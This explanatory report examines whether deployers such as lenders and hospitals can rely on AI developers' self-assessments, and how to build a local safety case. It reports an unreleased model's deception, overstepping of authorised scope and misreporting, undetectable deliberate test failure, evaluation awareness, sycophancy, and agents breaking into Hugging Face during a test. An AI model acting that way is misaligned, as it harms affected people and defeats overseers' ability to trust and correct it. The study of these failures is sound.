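Developers have better access to their models than anyone else. They can remove a model's safeguards, read its reasoning, compare it with unfinished versions and keep testing for months. They sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it probably couldn't detect GPT-6 Astra deliberately failing a test.

A self-assessment can also stop a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor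 on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions.

OpenAI probably gave something up by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. The faults would also have mattered to a bank or hospital, since an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did could damage records without anyone noticing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no capability threshold for either fault, so the company seems to have applied a standard beyond it.

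Anthropic also activated stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's slowdown in August as perhaps the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. These cases show that developers sometimes act on bad results, but not how often they release a model despite one, because outsiders rarely learn about those decisions.

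### How suppliers certify themselves in other fields

In many industries, suppliers can declare their own products safe. In the United States, car makers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves each model before sale. But the government writes the standards, buys cars to test, and can order a recall.

The EU AI Act also relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems. For example, before selling a loan-assessment product, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It checks the product's technical documentation against the rules on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight, and confirms that it designed and monitors the product as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts a CE mark on the product, registers it and keeps the documents for ten years. No outside body has to check the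 product before sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

The same procedure covers emergency triage systems and safety components in infrastructure. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, and so do many triage tools that count as medical devices.

In the loan example, the integrator, or a bank that builds its own tool, certifies its own compliance, while the developer of the underlying model certifies nothing about lending. A CE mark on a loan product is therefore the integrator's own declaration that the product meets the Act, and the integrator may have relied on the developer's documentation to make it. Lenders can't yet expect even this declaration, because the duties begin only in December 2027.

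Self-certification under the Act is also stricter than a developer's safety framework in that EU law sets the requirements, and national authorities can demand the provider's documents and order it to withdraw a product. A frontier model's developer mostly sets its own thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described California's SB 53 as asking a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it.

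Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares developers' self-assessment with accounting. American companies prepare their own accounts, but an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees that board. Gallagher draws on the Midas Project's records, so the article presents a critic's view, but the comparison is fair. A lender can compare two companies' profits because both follow the same rules, but two developers that each report meeting their own framework may have met very different standards.

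### Pressure, wording and revisions

A developer loses money if its own tests delay a model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that policy, crossing a threshold could force a very expensive slowdown while competitors carried on. As Gallagher notes, Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But when a developer reports that a model is below a threshold, outsiders can't tell how much the pressure affected a close decision.

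Vague wording makes such pressure harder to resist. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI denied any breach but called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitute measures.

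OpenAI may have intended this reading of its framework from the start. But it published the clarification in the safety report for the model it was releasing, and its own staff, including the Safety Advisory Group, judged that the model lacked the ability in question. A customer who read the framework the day before the release could reasonably have expected safeguards that OpenAI did not think it had promised. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

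In another of Gallagher's examples, Google released a February update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model applied, then later said Google had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

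The xAI case is clearer because the company had set a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the release as a violation. Outsiders could identify the problem this quickly only because xAI had published a number, which gives developers that want to avoid such criticism a reason to keep their limits vague.

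Developers can also weaken a rule before it applies. Stelling and colleagues found that a newer version of Google DeepMind's framework was less precise about several thresholds than an older one. The older version defined one threshold for AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Neither company clearly explained these changes.

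Anthropic explained why it dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it won't keep. That is a reasonable defence of the revision, but it also means a deployer shouldn't treat a developer's promise about future models as fixed.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that several frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 treat a model's measured performance as the most it could do, when it is only a minimum. They also argue that none of the frameworks they examined requires the company to estimate its total risk, including risk from dangers it hasn't thought of. They expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but their point about tests doesn't depend on this.

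### Tests that a model may recognise

A developer's results may also mislead if the model behaves better during a test than in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models, with an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better.

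A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, though it doesn't always. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The original results therefore probably made the model look slightly safer than it was.

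This problem affects outside assessors too, but a deployer can partly avoid it. A bank that tests a model on real loan files, through its own software, gives the model few signs of a test. The problem matters more for an agent with permission to move money than for a model that reads payslips, which has no obvious reason to perform differently in a test.

### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

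SaferAI, a French nonprofit, produced the most detailed comparison of what developers promise. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, which was based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

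Each framework received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 meant the framework didn't mention the topic, 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% meant the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for AI risk, while eight companies scored 0. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another first scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

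| Company | Overall score | Strongest area | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Reducing risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Finding risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Reducing risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Reducing risks (28%) | Finding risks (7%) |
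| Amazon | 18% | Reducing risks (23%) | Finding risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Finding risks (22%) | Reducing risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Reducing risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Finding and analysing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Reducing risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |
| Median | 18% | Reducing risks (21%) | Finding risks (16%) |

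A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The paper's summary gives 51%, apparently because it uses a lower maximum for analysing risks. Either way, most companies could improve considerably by copying commitments their competitors have already made, but even the combined best practices would leave large gaps.

The frameworks were particularly weak on dangers that developers haven't yet identified. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 on looking for them, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The median score on measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Seven companies made no commitment to internal audit, and none promised to let outside assessors publish their findings without interference. Ten companies scored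 at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

Cohere's last place shows why a deployer shouldn't use these scores to choose a supplier. Its framework comes closer than most to covering a lender's problems, but it gives few details about thresholds and governance and leaves out some of the catastrophic risks SaferAI expected it to cover. A low score means that a framework is weak by the standards of catastrophic risk management, not that the company's models are worse at reading payslips.

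The study scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with good internal practices and a short framework could score below one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process, but not whether the process would work, so a company could score well with thresholds that were far too high. Other researchers might score the same passage differently. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

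Some of the documents are now out of date. The scores above come from a version of the study that mentions Anthropic's February 2026 revision but still scores the policy of May 2025. Anthropic's 34% therefore reflects a commitment to pause that no longer exists. SaferAI published earlier ratings in 2024, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a set released in July 2025.

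The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent and covers more than frameworks, using evidence collected up to 3 June. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first among nine companies, with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The index found that companies had published fuller frameworks, some of which still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. eWEEK cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

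### Have companies kept their promises?

No complete record shows which safety commitments developers have kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangers, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting models' limitations. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

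The companies scored 53% on average, from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They averaged only 17% on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and eleven scored 0. A zero meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise and still scored 0. Some of the eleven, such as Adobe and Salesforce, had less reason to publish details because they mainly build products. The study is therefore good evidence that the public often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, though it doesn't show that companies broke half of them.

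Later promises have a similar record. When SaferAI did its study, six companies that had agreed in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists. The Future of Life Institute considers the public commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI an unreliable guide to what those companies do.

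Developers' own disclosures help show how their procedures fail. In October 2024, after a year under its policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and may have left out some common techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. It judged these lapses to pose little risk. The possible omission matters more than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

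OpenAI disclosed a more serious failure in its 2025 report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests and users' ratings looked good. None of the tests it relied on for the release measured flattery. A hospital using a model to check clinicians' decisions would be especially exposed to this fault, because the model might agree with a wrong diagnosis.

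The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had misjudged where the danger was. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring focused especially on models that staff used internally and on major training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. OpenAI's disclosure is useful, but customers got it only after another company had been harmed.

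Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI called for stronger outside rules than those in SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert suggested that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from competitors. Whatever the motive, even OpenAI no longer seems to think the present arrangement is enough.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about self-assessment, even when a regulator supervises it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of approved manufacturers check parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, and Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could automatically push its nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

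In a 2020 report, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, including a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, when Boeing's safety analysis had assumed about four. Boeing also made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible did not know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did this work for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

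The assumption about pilots and the late change both have parallels in AI. A hospital may assume that a nurse will catch a model's mistake within forty seconds, and an integrator may replace the model after the hospital has finished its tests. The comparison suggests that the hospital should test how people actually respond, and repeat the test after a change, no matter who did the original assessment.

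Manufacturers have done delegated work for the FAA for decades, during which flying has become extremely safe, so the Boeing crashes don't prove that such arrangements generally fail. Aviation has detailed public standards, accident investigators and a regulator that can ground every aircraft of one type. A developer that assesses a model under its own framework faces fewer outside checks than Boeing did.

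### Banks' internal models

With a supervisor's permission, a large bank can use its own models to estimate how many borrowers will default. Those estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses, and lower estimates usually mean less capital and higher returns.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that German banks systematically underreported risk when they used their own models, and did so more when they had more to gain. These banks needed a supervisor's approval and had to validate their models, so outside review did not remove the incentive. International rules agreed in 2017 now limit the benefit of underreporting. Once fully in force, they prevent a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, below 72.5% of the standard method's figure.

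If a bank predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 3% do, its staff and supervisor can see the error. A developer that rates a catastrophic risk, such as an engineered pandemic, as "very low" has no similar set of outcomes to check its estimate against. Independent challenge of the developer's reasoning therefore matters even more than it does for banks, because the developer will rarely discover an error from experience in time to correct it.

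Ordinary business errors, like loan defaults, can be counted. If a developer claims that its model misreads 1% of payslips, a lender can count the misreadings and check within weeks whether the figure holds for its own applicants. Self-assessment is therefore easiest to check for the kinds of harm that most safety frameworks leave out.

### A test for reliance

Before relying on a developer's statement, a deployer should ask four questions:

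- Is the claim about the model or about a particular use?
- Can someone else check it?
- Who loses if it is wrong?
- Does it still hold after an update?

The answers can differ a great deal between sentences in the same system card.

OpenAI makes this claim about the model in its Astra system card: "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". A jailbreak is an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Outside researchers can try the same kinds of attack on both models, although OpenAI can test more thoroughly. If the claim is wrong, the victims of an attack lose most, but OpenAI could also suffer if someone demonstrates the weakness publicly. The claim covers only those two models, so a bank that has moved to GPT-6.2 Astra needs a new result.

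A bank could reasonably use this claim to choose Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol for a public chatbot, but not to justify giving the chatbot access to customers' accounts. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts to get help with cyberattacks in OpenAI's test.

In the same system card, OpenAI lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories including chains of thought" among its steps to secure its own development and use of Astra. A trajectory is the full sequence of a model's actions in a task, and a chain of thought is its written reasoning. The claim is about OpenAI's conduct, so a customer can learn almost nothing from it about how the model will behave in a loan process. Customers also can't check it. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July, but OpenAI could change the monitoring again without changing the model or telling customers. If the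 monitoring fails, the loss may fall on a company that has no contract with OpenAI, as it did with Hugging Face. A lender should give this claim no weight when it assesses its own process.

OpenAI reported in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that "gpt-5-thinking has a hallucination rate 65% smaller than OpenAI o3". This claim is about the model and concerns the kind of error that could harm a loan applicant. OpenAI measured the rate on questions typical of ChatGPT, which are very different from a lender's payslips. The model had web search available, and OpenAI used another model to look for factual errors. The comparison also doesn't show how common errors remain. If the older model made errors in 20% of its factual claims, for instance, the newer one would still make them in 7%.

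If the claim doesn't hold for payslips, applicants lose loans and the lender loses good customers, while OpenAI's standard contract limits what the company would have to pay. The figure doesn't apply to later models. But the lender can check the claim for its own use without OpenAI's help, by running the old and new models on payslips whose figures its staff have verified.

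## How can a deployer show that its process is safe enough?

A deployer can write down what it believes about its process, collect evidence for each part, and look for anything that would prove it wrong. The result is an assurance case, usually called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) lists four parts of a safety case. The objective states how safe the system has to be. The argument explains why the system meets the objective, and evidence supports each step. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who uses the system and with which safeguards. Whoever writes the case has to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

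The claim in a lender's assurance case is about what happens to applicants, so proving that the lender followed good procedures isn't enough to complete it. The case also covers one system in one setting, so a developer's safety framework can't substitute for it.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals, and companies had to show how they met them. The approach spread after other disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. Aviation uses safety cases too. In England, an NHS standard called DCB0160 requires hospitals to prepare one when they introduce new health software.

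### A small case for the lender

Suppose the example lender wants to try its model on car loans first. It receives about 1,000 car-loan applications a week and refuses 20% of them. Its top claim might be that, for car loans of up to $30,000, the process using this version of the model wrongly refuses no more people than the old process and treats similar applicants alike.

The claim is deliberately narrow, so the lender can't use it to defend mortgages, larger loans or next year's model. The lender then breaks the claim into smaller ones and writes down a "defeater" for each, meaning something that would undermine it if true. In the table, an outsider is someone who neither built the process nor gains from its launch.

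| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Who can supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer allows this use and will keep this version available for a year | Usage policy and contract | The integrator can switch versions without telling the lender | Developer and integrator |
| Applicants can't change the result by hiding instructions in a document | System card results on such attacks, plus a few trial files | The lender's software passes on text that a person wouldn't see | Developer, then a local test |
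| Reading errors change the decision in fewer than 1 file in 1,000 | 3,000 files whose figures staff have checked | The test leaves out a common type of payslip | Local test |
| The process refuses no more creditworthy people than before | Both processes run on the same applications; loans to a few people the new one would refuse | Many of those people repay | Local test |
| Loan officers catch at least 80% of the serious errors that reach them | Files with planted errors | Officers catch planted errors but miss real ones | Local test |
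| Applicants who differ only in race get the same result | Paired applications and real outcomes | A gap appears among applicants with weak credit | Local test, checked by an outsider |
| The evidence supports the top claim | A review of the whole case | The reviewer finds a danger that the authors missed | Outsider |

The lender can rely on the developer's documents for facts that only the developer controls, such as how long a version will stay available. The documents also help the lender assess the risk from hidden instructions, because the developer has probably tried far more attacks than the lender could. The lender still has to check that its own software hasn't created a new way to attack. The developer's documents can't establish how often errors change this lender's decisions.

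Habli and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which an argument about the general-purpose model supports a separate argument about the system that uses it. In principle, a developer could write the first argument once and thousands of deployers could build on it. Connecting the two arguments is hard in practice, partly because the way developers build these models can be too complex for assurance methods designed around a single context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025, *What's Your Context*).

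To test the claim about creditworthy people, a lender can make loans to a small random sample of the applicants its new process would refuse. Some will default, and the lender has to count those losses as a cost of testing.

How independent the reviewer should be depends on how much harm a failure could cause. McDermid and colleagues note that in most industries the developer does much of the safety analysis, and that scrutiny becomes more independent as the potential harm grows. For a trial on car loans, a large lender's internal auditors might be enough. A hospital that wants a model to rank emergency patients should use a reviewer from outside its own organisation.

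### How many test cases are enough?

If the lender tests 3,000 files and finds no error that changes a decision, the true error rate could still be above zero, because the lender may have been lucky. A short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

1. Call the true error rate *p*. The chance that one file passes is 1 − *p*.
2. If the files are independent, the chance that *n* files all pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times.
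3. Find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. When *p* is small, this is the rate at which *p* × *n* is about 3.
4. The upper limit is therefore about 3/*n*. For 3,000 files, it is 0.1%.

The lender can then be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. On about 50,000 car-loan applications a year, that could mean up to 50 wrong decisions, and a manager has to decide whether that is acceptable. It probably is if the old process made 100 such errors a year.

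A single error in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 files. The lender should also choose the number of files before it starts, because the limit is unreliable if the team keeps adding files until the result looks good.

The calculation works only if the files are independent and resemble the ones the model will process in use. If all 3,000 payslips come from ten large employers, the lender may in effect have tested only ten layouts. The test might also include only salaried workers. Suppose one in ten live applicants is self-employed, and the model makes a serious error on 5% of their files. The overall error rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit, even though the test found no serious errors. *TRIAGE*, a review of diagnostic AI, warns that results on stored data can substantially overestimate reliability in use, because clinicians work with interruptions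 and incomplete information.

Comparing two refusal rates takes many more people. Suppose the lender randomly assigns applicants to the old process or the new one, and wants to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 22%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power).

1. Multiply each refusal rate by the matching approval rate: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716. Add them to get 0.3316.
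2. Divide by the square of the difference, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The result is 829.
3. Multiply by 7.85, the standard figure for these levels of risk and power. The answer is about 6,500 people in each group.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% and 21% | 25,600 |

At 1,000 applications a week, comparing refusal rates of 20% and 22% would take 13 weeks. If the rise were real, the deployer would refuse about 130 extra people during the trial.

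The lender needs far fewer applications if it runs both processes on the same ones, because differences between applicants then cancel out. Suppose the new process would refuse 3% of applicants whom the old one approves, and approve 1% whom the old one refuses. The refusal rate still rises by two percentage points, but the lender needs only about 800 applications to detect the rise. It can also keep using the old process for every real decision, so nobody loses a loan because of the test.

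### From first limits to retesting

Before any testing, the lender should decide what the model may do. It could let the model read documents and recommend approval, but send every possible refusal to a loan officer. The model then couldn't refuse anyone by itself, although it could still approve loans that people can't afford.

The lender should also fix its targets at this stage. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a system that decides which of a medical AI's answers can skip human review. The researchers decided in advance that half the answers should skip review and that at least 95% of those should be correct. On one set of test cases, no version of the system met the target, so they also reported results against a 90% target. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a lender that lowers its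 target after a failed test has not shown what it set out to show. It should keep human review for all files of the kind tested.

The next step is a silent run on live applications, with the model's output hidden from staff. This also shows the lender its real mix of applicants, which old files may not. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that ran an X-ray-reading tool silently, then used the results to prepare a DCB0160 safety case. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording delays, missing data and how often a model receives cases it wasn't designed for, as well as its accuracy. There is little official guidance on planning a silent run. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, notes that healthcare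 has no formal guidance on them.

A staged release then tests how staff respond. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes how three NHS hospitals introduced Paige Prostate, a tool that looks for cancer in images of tissue. The hospitals first recorded their results without AI. Then, in a small pilot followed by a larger study, pathologists made their own diagnosis and locked it before looking at the tool's answer. In the final phase, they could use the tool whenever they liked.

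Locking the diagnoses made it possible to see exactly what the tool had changed. Pathologists revised 21 of 386 cases after seeing its output, and five of those changes could have affected treatment. But the third hospital completed only 11 cases in the larger study before moving to full use, because recording and resolving each disagreement took too much time. A lender that plans a similar phase should allow for the extra work, or busy loan officers may skip it.

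Staff can also behave differently because they know they will see the model's answer. In one of the revised cases, the pathologist had noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering another test, but expected the AI to support that decision. Loan officers who decide first may likewise be less careful than they were before the trial, so the lender should also compare their work with earlier records.

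After launch, the lender needs to know which results should make it act, and it can set those thresholds using its usual weekly variation. With 1,000 applications a week and a normal refusal rate of 20%, the weekly rate typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance.

| What the lender checks each week | Investigate | Stop using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Above 22.5% | Above 24% |
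| Reading errors that change the decision, in 200 files checked by hand | One | Two or more |
| Planted errors that loan officers catch | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| Model version | The integrator announces a change | The version changes without notice |

Chance alone would push the measured refusal rate above 22.5% about once a year, which is a tolerable number of false alarms. If the true rate rose to 22%, the measured rate would have about an 80% chance of exceeding 22.5% within four weeks. By then the lender would have refused about 80 extra people, so it should correct the fault and reopen the recent refusals.

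The stop rule should name someone who can switch off the model without asking the manager whose targets depend on it. The lender also needs enough trained staff to go back to the old process. If it has already dismissed them, it will be under great pressure to explain the warning away.

The lender needs fresh evidence for each new model version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard argument for updates. The deployer shows that it controlled the change and can reverse it, that the new version does no worse than the old one, and that regular measurements remain within limits the deployer set beforehand. The lender could run the new version on its stored files and then silently on about 800 live applications. It should add recent files each time, because an integrator that has seen the old ones may have adjusted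 its product to do well on them.

### Two published cases

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for Paige's tools at one of the three NHS hospitals. The tools are not language models, but the hospital was in much the same position as any deployer that buys a finished product. Regulators had already approved the tools, and the hospital could not adjust them.

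The team mapped each step from the biopsy to the final report, and asked what would happen if information was missing, late or wrong. They identified eight hazards and compared them with the developer's own list. Some hazards became clear only in local use. For example, the hospital removed patients' identities before sending images to the tool, and matched the results to patients afterwards. This protected privacy, but it meant a result could reach the wrong patient's file. To prevent this, the hospital's IT staff built a link that opened the right results from each patient's record.

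The case is also unfinished. It rests on claims that particular measures control each risk. For a missed cancer, these measures include the developer's testing, staff training and a further laboratory test. The published version marks the evidence for all of these claims as still to be developed. The team had too little data to calculate the risks, so it estimated them by judgment. It also did not assess how well pathologists catch the tool's mistakes. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige during the study. The paper is a good model for finding hazards, but it doesn't establish that the process was safe.

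Lee and colleagues describe a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers assessing government tenders. On 200 invented tenders, the AI and a human were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The team had set a limit of 5%, and concluded that the government could safely adopt the process.

That conclusion is too strong for 200 cases. If the percentages are shares of the tenders, each represents about six tenders, and they differ by less than one. The team reported 95% confidence that the AI's figure was below 5%, but a standard exact calculation would put the upper limit slightly above 5%. The tenders were also invented, and two reviewers who agree can both choose the wrong supplier. The pilot supports a longer trial on real tenders, run alongside the existing process.

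### Do these cases only confirm what their authors believe?

Someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe may choose tests it will pass. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to this motivated reasoning. For instance, they might test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. A lender that has already paid for a product has the same temptation.

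The best-known example of a safety case failing is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that many of the people involved had assumed it was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork. Buhl and colleagues report that several critics of the method itself, including Nancy Leveson, think safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead.

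Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is for gathering evidence about risks, provided work on it starts early and continues as long as the system is in use. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written just before release to justify a finished product. By that standard, a lender should start its case before it chooses a model, while the evidence can still affect that choice.

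A deployer can also have outsiders review its safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not secretly work against its users. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any fault particular to the company. Those who write a safety case can also invite structured criticism. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form that records each objection, who raised it, which claim it affects, when it might arise and what risk remains after the response.

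These replies explain how to write a better safety case, but they don't show that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence of this is lacking, and Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider the method effective. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a safety case helps a lender spot missing evidence, because a table of claims makes it obvious which ones have none. This is useful even if nobody finds the finished argument persuasive.

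### What a small deployer can do

A lender with 5,000 applications a year and no test staff can still make a limited case that its process is safe enough. Collecting 3,000 new files would take seven months, but collecting 300 would take only about three weeks, and 300 are enough to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. At five minutes per file, checking those 300 would take 25 hours. A 1% limit is too loose for automatic decisions but may be good enough if a loan officer compares every income figure with the original document. Collecting the 800 files needed to compare the old and new processes would take about two months.

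The lender can get help with the rest. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* offers ready-made methods and worked examples. The lender can ask its integrator for results from the customers most like itself. It can also use a language model to help look for weaknesses. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's output raised doubts about whether one set of test logs in a self-driving car's safety case could support two different claims. The output didn't fully follow the required format, so a person still has to judge which objections matter.

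A small hospital that sees too few emergencies to test a triage tool could let the tool move patients up the queue but never down. An emergency the tool missed would then wait about as long as it does today, unless the tool moved up so many other patients that the rest waited longer, which the hospital would need to watch for.

Some deployers should not go ahead. A lender that can't find out when its model changes can't keep its evidence current, and one that never checks refused applications won't discover which ones it refused wrongly. A hospital should not use a tool to send patients home if it can't follow up on them. A utility should not let a model control equipment without both an independent protection system and staff who can run the plant by hand. In each case, the organisation can still use the model for work that someone checks before it affects anyone, such as drafting a summary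 to be read beside the original documents.
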